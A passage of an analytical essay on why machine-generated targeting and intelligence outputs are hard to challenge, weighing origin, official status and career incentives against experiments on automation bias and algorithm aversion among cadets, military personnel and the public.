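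An official format can also prompt questions. The NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" template includes a matrix that shows whether software interpreted the image or only distributed the product. According to Breaking Defense, Vice Admiral Whitworth said commanders and the president need to know this so they can "possibly ask additional questions".

### Why a machine output is hard to question

Military staffs depend on people explaining themselves. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell list conditions under which machine learning works well, including that nobody needs a detailed explanation of how the system reached its answer. The article *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* cites this list and responds that commanders often press subordinates to justify their decisions, and that intelligence officers have to show evidence for their assessments.

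Suppose an officer calls the analyst who assessed a warehouse. He asks which image she used, when the drone took it, and whether she considered that the building might be a market. Within minutes, he may learn that she based her assessment on one photograph from last spring.

If an assessment comes from software, the officer may see only a symbol, a score of 87 per cent and a time stamp from this morning. The time stamp shows when the program last recalculated the score. The sighting of trucks used in the calculation may be an hour old, while the entry identifying the building as an army depot may be nine years old. Unless the program lists its inputs with their dates, the officer can't tell how old they are from the screen, and the person operating the program may not know either.

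But people can be opaque too. A handler will often refuse to name his informant, and an analyst may be asleep or have moved to another post. People may also be wrong about what they saw. On the Vincennes, several of the crew were wrong about the airliner's altitude, which the ship's data tapes had recorded correctly. Software can store the origin and date of every input more reliably than a person can remember them. Much of the secrecy described in the second premise is therefore a design fault, though a list of inputs still would not explain why a detection model classifies a certain shape as a truck.

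Being able to question a person also helps only if someone does so. Anyone at the three CIA meetings could have asked the officer how he had located the building. Some CIA employees knew where the Chinese embassy was, Tenet said, but nobody consulted them because nobody was looking for the embassy.

### Who has to prove the error

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Whoever challenges the computer must therefore show that it was wrong. Before 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer document as evidence first had to prove that the computer was operating properly, according to the Ministry's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*.

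Under the presumption that computers work correctly, courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran local branches of the Post Office, after its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing from their branches. Horizon was faulty, but proving that required evidence from inside the system. Computer Weekly's opinion article *The Data Bill* points out that the Post Office had access to Horizon through its contractor Fujitsu, while the defendants did not and could only point to the shortfalls. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords was still calling the presumption an "absurdity", as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records.

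Mason writes in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that, in principle, a defendant needs only a little evidence to rebut the presumption, after which the burden moves to whoever relies on the document. The Ministry of Justice also blames the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption could not have fully prevented. It warns that trials could slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device works. Every organisation needs some default, because a headquarters could not finish a target list if it demanded fresh proof of every entry in its database.

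In American targeting, whoever proposes a new target has to assemble the evidence for it. Once an entry is in the database of record, the burden of proof shifts to anyone who doubts it. A site wrongly labeled an "army depot" keeps that label until someone files a data change request and makes the case against it.

The burden of proof may fall on the doubter even where the rules put it on the proposer. Before the Belgrade bombing, an intelligence officer whose usual work had nothing to do with the proposed target heard about it by chance and remembered information that put the arms agency a block away. On 4 May he telephoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target, and that evening he found more evidence for his suspicion. He then left for a training course. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the target was on the list for that night. He rang Naples again but could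 not reach the same man, and another officer told him that the aircraft was already on its way.

Accounts differ on what he said in that call. Tenet reported that the officers in Europe took him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target. FAIR's *New York Times reports on embassy bombing investigation* relays the newspaper's finding that he had no authority to review targets, and the Naples officers' claim that he did not make his questions "sound grave enough". He could explain how he knew, and he was right to doubt that the building was the arms agency's headquarters, though he did not suspect it was an embassy. But his calls, like the spoken remark on the Vincennes, did not oblige anyone to check the target again, so the coordinates were treated as valid unless he could prove them wrong, even though nobody had properly established them.

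### What a mistaken challenge costs

Research on doctors gives the fourth premise some support. Researchers at Brown University presented more than 1,300 people with hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, such as bleeding in the brain. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants considered the radiologist more culpable if an AI system had found the abnormality. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, an account of a later study, notes that these participants were less likely to hold him liable if he had agreed with the AI.

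Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested a case in which following the AI could conflict with following standard practice. A hospital's AI system recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for a cancer patient, and the doctor then gives one of the two doses. The patient is harmed in every version. The study asked 1,202 American adults to rate from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. Their average ratings were as follows.

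| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Doctors gained 0.42 points for agreeing with the AI, whichever dose they gave, and 0.29 for keeping to standard care. A doctor who rejected the AI's advice and kept to standard care scored about as well as one who followed the AI and departed from standard care. This suggests that people who contradict a machine are safer if they can cite another recognised authority. An analyst who can point to a written rule against striking a target without recent imagery may be in a better position than one who has only a hunch about the building.

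These differences are small and come from an online survey about one invented patient. German adults gave the AI's agreement less weight, about 0.3 points for the standard dose and almost nothing for the other dose. Judging a doctor after a patient has suffered also differs from deciding whether to promote an analyst who delayed a strike.

A challenge also forces people to look again, so they usually find out if it was mistaken, whereas a mistaken acceptance may never come to light. If an analyst would lose 50 points of reputation for accepting a false target, but only one such mistake in 20 becomes known, her expected loss is 2.5 points per mistake. A 5-point penalty for every mistaken challenge would be twice as large.

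The aftermath of Belgrade is a counterexample. *CIA sacks officer over China embassy bombing* (Dejevsky, 2000) reports that the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers for failing to identify the target properly, while Tenet commended the officer who had raised doubts, even though those doubts did not stop the strike. But the mistake could not stay hidden, because the building belonged to a foreign government that demanded punishments. If the bomb had hit an empty office, probably nobody would have investigated who accepted the coordinates.

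People might also blame an officer more for trusting a machine than for trusting a colleague, which would give him a reason to be more careful with machines. The evidence is mixed. In an experiment on selfish and generous decisions, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that people shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one. When the decision-maker followed selfish advice, the average scores were 37.8 for the human adviser and 35.7 for the AI. But people did not punish the decision-maker any less for following a human than for following an AI. The research reviewed in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) includes one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one and another in which they blamed it more.

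In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans about drone strikes that killed civilians by mistake, and found that respondents blamed the operator less as the machine's autonomy increased. An operator's superiors may be less forgiving than the public. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) expects armed forces to write rules that hold commanders and operators responsible for accidents with autonomous systems, as they do when ships run aground. Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes an unfair version of this, in which the nearest human operator takes too much of the blame.

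### The challenge threshold

A simple model shows how the third and fourth premises work together. An analyst suspects that an official entry is wrong. Let p be the chance of error as she sees it, B the benefit to her if she makes a correct challenge, K the penalty if her challenge is mistaken, and e the effort it takes, which she spends either way. If silence counts as zero, the expected value of a challenge is:

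pB − (1 − p)K − e

This is above zero when p is greater than (K + e)/(B + K). That fraction is her challenge threshold, the chance of error above which she expects to gain by speaking up. A heavier burden of proof raises e, and a greater risk to her career raises K. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

| Situation | B | K | e | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and safe to challenge | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 14% |
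| Higher penalty only | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 37% |
| More effort only | 10 | 1 | 3 | 36% |
| Higher penalty and more effort | 10 | 5 | 3 | 53% |
| The same, with twice the benefit | 20 | 5 | 3 | 32% |

In the invented town with 20 military buildings, a flagged building had a 31 per cent chance of being civilian. An analyst who knows this would challenge the flag if her threshold were 14 per cent, but not if it were 53 per cent. She doubts the flag equally in both cases, and she may fully understand the software. Training her to be more sceptical of machines would therefore do little, unless it raised her estimate of the chance that the building is civilian above what the evidence supports.

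The last row covers the case where people blame officers more for trusting a machine. B includes the blame she avoids by catching an error, so harsher blame raises B and makes a challenge more attractive. With B at 20, the threshold falls to 32 per cent, just above her estimate for the flagged building.

In the model so far, a correct challenge always succeeds, but the Belgrade officer was right about the location and still failed. If a correct challenger persuades others only half the time, and bears the penalty K whenever she fails to, the thresholds double. The lowest rises from 14 to 27 per cent. The one at 53 per cent rises above 100, so in that case a challenge would not be worthwhile even if she were certain of the error. A burden of proof that she can't meet therefore does more harm than one that only takes up her time.

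The organisation's interests differ from hers. If the organisation gains 100 by catching a false target and loses 3 by taking a second look, it should want a second look whenever the chance of error exceeds 3 per cent. Her own threshold is 53 per cent, so she would stay silent when the chance of error is between 3 and 53 per cent, even though the organisation would want to hear from her. The model leaves out people who speak up anyway, out of duty or stubbornness. The Belgrade officer, for example, had nothing obvious to gain from his calls.

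*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who chooses between a safe and a risky option, using her own information and an algorithm's recommendation. She faces an added penalty, such as an audit or a public backlash, for going against the recommendation. She therefore follows it more than her information warrants, even though she does not overestimate its accuracy. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that if the penalty for rejecting one kind of recommendation rises, the algorithm should generally make that recommendation less often, and that it should sometimes withhold advice when it is least certain. By this reasoning, a targeting program should recommend strikes less often if its users fear rejecting a "strike" recommendation.

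Making disagreement easier does not guarantee better decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied judges who decided on bail with an algorithm's advice and frequently overrode it. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges could replace the recommendation with their own decision, which is riskier than only challenging it. If an analyst mistakenly challenges a correct output, the result is a second look and perhaps a delay, and the output survives if the re-examination is competent.

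### Origin, status and stated confidence

The common comparison of an official machine output with an analyst's informal note mixes up three properties. Origin is who or what produced an item. Official status is the standing an organisation gives the item, for example by entering it in the database of record or by expecting staff to follow its recommendation unless they have a reason not to. Stated confidence is how certain the item is said to be, such as "85 per cent" or "likely". These properties can vary independently. The false location in Belgrade had a human origin and official status, and the package contained no statement of doubt about it.

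A change to Kentucky's bail rules comes close to isolating the effect of official status. Judges there already received an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend or miss a court date. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to demand money bail from defendants with low or moderate predicted risk, but the algorithm calculated risk as before. Albright (2025) found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 50 per cent compared with the high-risk group.

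Some of that rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the predictions, because the policy also required them to consider the risk level. Albright estimated that judges had already used it in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the other cases, she still attributed a 30 to 40 per cent increase in marginal cases to the recommendation itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, and in those cases a judge could hardly have learned anything new from the risk level.

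Albright's explanation supports the fourth premise. If a judge releases someone who then reoffends, part of the blame now goes to whoever designed the recommendation, so the judge bears less of it. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, since some judges may have treated the policy as a rule to obey. Either way, official status had an effect that the machine's prediction alone did not. Albright also cites earlier research on sentencing guidelines, which were much simpler than a modern algorithm. Because the guidelines were official, recommendations made too high or too low by calculation mistakes still changed the sentences people received.

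The career motive may grow stronger under public scrutiny. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards. The judges may have been protecting themselves by deferring to the algorithm, but detaining people is also the safer choice for a judge who fears headlines about a released criminal, so the algorithm may have mattered less than the election.

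Disclosing a machine's error rate can weaken its authority. When the Brown researchers gave participants the AI's error rates, participants were less harsh on the radiologist who disagreed with it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. With an error rate, a dissenting analyst could defend an objection by saying, for example, that the program wrongly flags one civilian building in ten and that this might be one of them.

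A case in which the machine's output is informal and the analyst's report is official helps separate the effect of official status from the effect of machine origin. An experimental detection program that no headquarters has approved posts a message about the warehouse in a chat between two analysts. A senior analyst's formal assessment of the same building is already in the database of record.

| | Machine alert | Analyst's assessment |
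|---|---|---|
| Origin | Experimental software | A person |
| Official status | None | Approved and on record |
| Stated confidence | 80% that the building is a clinic | "Likely" to be an army depot |

The stated confidence is about the same, since 80 per cent counts as "likely" in NATO's terms. A lieutenant who doubts the alert can ignore it, and nobody will ask him why. If he doubts the assessment, he has to file a request, find evidence and perhaps annoy its author. Three of the four premises now make the assessment harder to challenge, because it looks checked, others presume it correct, and a mistaken objection to it could hurt him. Only the second premise still makes the alert harder to challenge, because the lieutenant can ring the senior analyst and ask how she knows but may have no way to find out what the alert is based on.

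If the headquarters approves the program and puts its output on record, while the analyst's view survives only as a chat message, the program's output becomes harder to challenge than the analyst's view. This happens even though neither the program nor the analyst has become more accurate or gained new information. The fear that people can't challenge machines is therefore largely a fear about what organisations make official. Whether a machine produced the output matters less directly, because software can fill official records much faster than analysts can, and each entry may be hard to trace.

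If a machine's output and an analyst's report have the same official status, it is not obvious which is harder to challenge. A human report can carry its author's rank and the loyalty of people who have served with her. A lieutenant who tells a colonel that his assessment is wrong may damage their working relationship, apart from any duty to obey him. A program cannot take offense or write the lieutenant's next appraisal, so its output may be easier to challenge. That difference shrinks if the colonel chose the program and has praised it to his superiors. Experiments can test how much origin matters by itself by presenting the same advice as coming from a machine or from a person, provided they give both the same official standing.

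## Experiments comparing machine advice with human advice

Two experiments on identifying aircraft, one with the general public and one with West Point cadets, gave people advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a human analyst. A study of Israeli military personnel made a similar comparison using simulated strikes. An Australian simulation and a survey of officers at American war colleges included no human adviser, but both are relevant to how readily soldiers believe machines.

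### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples represent only city dwellers. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. They learned which features to look for, such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then judged ten test pictures with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of ten or seven seconds.

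After giving a first answer, the participant usually received advice and could then switch to the other answer. The adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still going through it. In about one round in nine, the participant got no advice and the first answer stood. Unknown to participants, the experimenters chose at random whether the advice would be right, so every kind of adviser was right about half the time, regardless of how much testing it was said to have had.

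In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. A human analyst changed more minds than an algorithm when the adviser was described as well tested, but fewer when described as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect even a half-trained algorithm to beat a half-trained analyst.

Participants' own skill affected how often they switched their answers more than the adviser's testing did. Testing added less than two percentage points for either human or AI advice. With AI advice, people who had got every practice picture right switched 18 per cent of the time, while those who had got none right switched more than 25 per cent of the time. The most skilled participants had a mild preference for human advice, following a well-tested human in about 24 per cent of rounds, a well-tested algorithm in 20 per cent and an untested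 algorithm in 16 per cent.

A switching rate doesn't measure automation bias, though, because it includes the times when good advice led someone to correct a wrong answer. On average, participants got 53 per cent of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing. Suppose someone does equally well in the test rounds, and switches exactly when she was wrong and the advice is right. She is wrong at first in 47 per cent of rounds, and the advice is right in half of those, so she switches in 23.5 per cent of all rounds. That is almost exactly the average rate, yet she shows no automation bias. The real participants can't have used the advice that well, but the rate alone doesn't show how far they fell short.

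### The curve linking AI background to reliance

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. Novices would distrust it, people with a little knowledge would overrate it, and those with a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. The middle step is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident.

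To test this, the researchers gave each participant an AI background score between 0 and 1. Familiarity, such as having heard about AI in the news, counted for 40 per cent of the score, experience, such as programming or using AI applications, for another 40, and two quiz questions for the rest. They then fitted a curve to the rounds with AI advice. The chance of switching rose from 20 per cent for people with no background to a peak of 25, then fell to 16 for those with the highest scores. The curve for familiarity alone was steeper, rising from 19 to 29 per cent and then falling to 22.

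The curve comes from a logit model, which adds up each factor's effect on the logarithm of the odds. For a background score b, the model changes the log odds of switching by

1.289b − 1.547b²

The first term pushes the odds up and the second pulls them down, slowly at first and then faster. They balance at the peak, where b = 1.289/(2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Starting from the reported 20 per cent, the formula gives these values:

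| Background score | Change in log odds | Odds of switching | Chance of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.42 | +0.27 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 0.86 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 1 | −0.26 | 0.19 | 16% |

The reported low of 16 per cent matches a score of 1. But the highest score in the paper's summary statistics is 0.86, where the formula gives 19 per cent, about the same as for complete novices. So the lowest part of the curve seems to be an extrapolation beyond the scores in the sample. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly, so the sample included few real experts. The raw averages also fall, from a peak near the mean score of 0.22, so the downturn is not just a product of the formula.

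If novices and experts switch equally often, the curve can't show that the experts are better calibrated, because one group might switch mostly when the algorithm is right and the other mostly when it is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn give better evidence in their appendix, which covers people who did poorly during practice and then switched after AI advice. Among those with little AI background, about half of the switches were improvements, as one would expect from chance. Among those with the most background, the share was nearly 70 per cent. This suggests that knowledge helps people tell good advice from bad, though people who know about AI may also be more attentive or better at puzzles.

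### What the West Point cadets did

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of extra credit. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

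The cadets cared much more about testing than about origin. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. They switched in 6.5 per cent of rounds with an AI adviser and in 6.1 per cent with a human one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The civilians hardly distinguished between advisers. They switched in 11.7 per cent of rounds with well-tested advisers and 11.4 per cent with the others, and in 12.1 per cent with AI advisers and 11.1 per cent with human ones.

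The experiment did not vary official status, so the cadets might still have deferred more to an algorithm that a headquarters had approved. It was reasonable for them to pay attention to testing given what they knew, even though the claim of testing was worthless in this experiment.

It is unclear how often the cadets switched. The paper's descriptive tables put the rates at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, while the text gives 6.5 and 11.6, about half as much. Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference. The figures in the text may be based on switches from only half of the rounds, divided by the total number of rounds. Such an error would reduce every group's rate by about the same proportion, so the comparisons between advisers may well still hold, but the rates themselves are unreliable.

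### Three rates from the same trials

Kahn and colleagues' main result is that the cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the civilians, in 3.9 per cent of rounds compared with 9.0 per cent. This analysis used only the easier rounds with AI advice. A regression in the same paper gives 8.3 and 18.2 per cent for what looks like the same behaviour.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
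| Rounds in which they followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Regression estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of rounds with correct advice, if half was correct | 89% | 90% |

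The lower figures are shares of all rounds, including those in which the advice was right. The regression uses only the rounds with wrong advice, so its figures are about twice as high. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes towards AI, which is probably why its figures don't exactly match a simple division by the number of those rounds. The regression's 8.3 per cent is the better measure of how often cadets follow a machine's wrong advice. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent, well below the civilians' interval of 15.0 to 21.3 per cent.

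The last row of the table is harder to believe, because rejecting correct advice nine times in ten would be unusually stubborn. The counts suggest a simpler explanation.

Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and about four in nine of these rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 in total. Kahn and colleagues analysed 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. They counted advice as followed only when a cadet switched answers. A cadet who was right and kept the answer after the algorithm agreed would therefore have counted as rejecting correct advice.

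The published rates of algorithm aversion can be roughly corrected. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right. If they did as well in the test, and half of the advice was correct, the algorithm was right and they were wrong in about 59 rounds. They refused to switch in 30 of these, or about half. The same calculation for the civilians, who got 52 per cent right in practice, gives a refusal rate of about 80 per cent. These estimates are shaky because the test pictures were harder than the practice ones, but the two groups may have differed considerably in algorithm aversion despite their nearly equal published rates.

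The correction also raises the rates for wrong advice, to about 10 per cent for the cadets and 35 per cent for the civilians, but the cadets still do much better.

It is unclear why the cadets did better than the civilians. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, and unlike the civilians, the cadets all came from one country and one selective institution. They also knew more about AI, but in the regression neither that knowledge nor practice scores significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may have helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also warier of AI. Among civilians, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

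### Israeli personnel and simulated strikes

For *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, raised the possibility that personnel might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or might prefer human assessments because they worry about the AI's limits and about who answers for its mistakes.

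An abstract that the security writer Schneier (2026) reprinted in his post *AI for Military Support* reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. It also reports that adding explanations to the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion. According to a reader who commented below the post, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second showed participants three points of source data with each strike. The reader said that the preference for human analysts weakened when participants could see more of what the AI had used.

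The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it doesn't show whether the aversion would change one decision in fifty or one in three.

The link with collateral damage could also arise without people trusting machines less when more lives are at stake. An officer might be 90 per cent sure of a target when a human analyst has identified it and 80 per cent sure when software has. He approves a strike on an isolated building if he is at least 70 per cent sure, but requires 85 per cent if there are families next door. He would then accept either source for the isolated building but only the analyst for the one near families, even though his trust in each source is the same in both cases.

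| | Certainty he demands | Human analyst's target (90%) | Software's target (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated building | 70% | Approves | Approves |
| Families next door | 85% | Approves | Refuses |

The officer distrusts the software equally in both cases, but an experimenter who recorded only the officer's approvals would find algorithm aversion in the second case and none in the first. Whether the officer's distrust is a mistake depends on how accurate the software and the analyst are. If the software is right 80 per cent of the time and the analyst 90 per cent, his reliance is perfectly calibrated.

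In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Shereshevsky complains that writers on military targeting assert automation bias without empirical evidence so often that it may become conventional wisdom. His own study is good evidence that automation bias is not inevitable, but weaker evidence about how a busy targeting cell behaves, because no lives are at stake in a simulation. Another reader of Schneier's post wondered whether the personnel were more careful because they knew they were being studied.

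The Israeli personnel distinguished between human and machine sources, while the West Point cadets hardly did, possibly because their tasks differed. A cadet could compare the aircraft with a guide and needed the adviser only as a second opinion. Someone who has to approve a strike based on intelligence can't look at the target independently, so the source matters more.

### Australian cadets and labels on a screen

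In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy in charge of a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each trainee watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers. Trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but the rules allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent. Aiming a rifle counted as hostile intent, but holding a phone or a camera did not.

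Some clips had correct labels of the kind that object-recognition software produces, some had wrong ones, and the rest had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly.

The trainees did have something to learn from the labels. Dobos and colleagues report estimates for each feature of the clips, which can be turned into probabilities if their model is an ordinary logit. On that assumption, trainees watching the sharper version of the first set of clips decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when he had a camera. They usually shot the man with the camera, and correct labels did not noticeably reduce this error.

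The study was small, however, and could have missed a moderate effect. For the same clips, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of correct labels runs from a one-third decrease in the odds of a right decision to a one-half increase, compared with the average clip.

The trainees also had good reason to ignore the labels. The experimenters had warned them that the labels might be wrong, and they could see the stranger for themselves. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people prefer their own eyes to an unfamiliar technology, even one they believe to be accurate. A commander who sees only a symbol on a map can't look for himself or herself. No human called out "camera" in the study, so it can't show whether the trainees were ignoring machines in particular or would have ignored any advice.

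### What war-college officers say they trust

The cadets and trainees had little or no experience of command. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They were more senior, most were aged 36 to 55, and future generals and admirals come from this group.

The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate descriptions whose features vary at random. Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. Nine features varied, including the technology's purpose and precision, how much people controlled it, who regulated it and how many civilians died. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how much each one changed the average rating.

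| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian casualties instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |

A change of 0.31 is about one and a quarter points on the original scale, so civilian deaths mattered far more than anything else in the table. Whether China or an American ally also used the technology made no clear difference. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but added that AI was a big part of the future.

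These officers' answers did not show blind deference. But Lushenko measured trust rather than reliance, and an officer who gives a technology a middling score may still accept its output when tired. The descriptions also included the results. People would trust a system less after reading that it had killed a thousand civilians, but an officer who has to approve a target doesn't yet know who will die.

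Among the five studies' findings, the effect of regulation comes closest to a test of official status. Officers trusted a technology more when an outside authority regulated it, even with its precision held constant. American regulation raised trust about as much as international regulation did. None of the studies tested the effect of entering a particular output in a database of record, which is different from approving a technology.

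### Conditions the experiments leave out

None of the five studies varied the rank of the adviser or of the person who would hear a challenge to the advice. Cadets who disagreed with the algorithm did not have to explain why to a senior officer who had bought it.

Participants also faced no penalty for wrongly challenging the advice. At West Point, cadets received a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points for finishing the survey, whatever they answered. The experiments can therefore show whether people doubt a machine, but not whether they would say so if speaking up might harm their careers.

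Participants had little time to become tired. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish, and the Australian video clips total about four minutes. Lushenko notes that his survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis.

Participants in the aircraft experiments had little chance to form a habit of relying on the advice. They saw at most ten pieces of it, about half of them wrong, and got feedback only during practice. An analyst who has used a good program for six months may have seen it be right thousands of times, and people tend to stop checking after that much success. The participants' low rates of automation bias may therefore be weak evidence about an analyst with a long and mostly good experience of one system.

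In the aircraft experiments, participants also had to answer before they saw any advice, and were then reminded of their answer. This probably encouraged them to stick to it. In a headquarters, analysts often see the advice first, because the footage reaches them with boxes already drawn around the trucks.

The aircraft experiments could not produce errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. Kahn and colleagues point out that when no advice came, the round ended after the first answer. To study such errors, an experimenter would have to hide a target such as a rocket launcher in hours of footage, make sure the software did not flag it, and count how many analysts still found it.

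## How a chain of command changes deference to machines

The participants in those experiments decided alone and without orders. An officer in a headquarters usually sees a machine's output after other people have approved it. He has a deadline, he may know that his superior already believes the output, and software may have narrowed his options. Under these conditions, an organisation can rely on a machine more than any of its members would alone.

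### What three signatures are worth

Armed forces guard against mistakes by having several people review the same item in turn. Suppose a program wrongly lists a market as an army depot, and three officers review the entry. If each officer independently catches half of all errors, the chance that all three miss this error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent.

Now suppose each officer checks only one entry in five and signs the rest unchecked. He still catches half the errors in the entries he checks, so he catches one error in ten overall, and about 73 per cent of errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) get past all three officers. If all three check every entry against the same wrong record that misled the program, every error gets through, however careful they are.

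A fourth officer sees three signatures in each case. The table shows how likely a signed entry is to be wrong if the program errs on one entry in five and the reviewers never reject a correct one.

| How the three officers work | Errors that pass | Chance that a signed entry is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each checks every entry independently | 12.5% | 3% |
| Each checks one entry in five | 73% | 15% |
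| All consult the same wrong record | 100% | 20% |

If the fourth officer assumes that the others did their work, he will put the risk at 3 per cent and may sensibly spend his time on something else. But the other three may have reasoned the same way, each signing because the other two had already looked at the entry or would do so later.

Adding reviewers doesn't help much. It takes seven officers who each check one entry in five to catch as many errors as one officer who checks every entry. An extra reviewer can let more errors through if the others check fewer entries as a result. Two officers who check everything let 25 per cent of errors through, but if a third joins and each checks only half the entries, 42 per cent get through.

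On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system took each other's reports as confirmation. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that US Central Command found a Patriot battery had mistaken a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also marked the jet as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Patriot missiles shot down the jet, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

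The batteries' agreement was probably weaker evidence than it seemed, because both used the same type of equipment and so were prone to the same mistakes. A pilot who had seen the jet would have been a better second source.

### When only the junior sees the error

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963, an experimenter told 40 men to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake. Of the 40 men, 26 continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In a later version, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 men went on to the maximum. An analyst may also find it much easier to object after a colleague has done so.

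Critics have pointed out that some of Milgram's participants suspected the shocks were fake. His volunteers also had no officer training and no legal duty to refuse unlawful orders. And carrying out an order is different from failing to tell a superior he is wrong.

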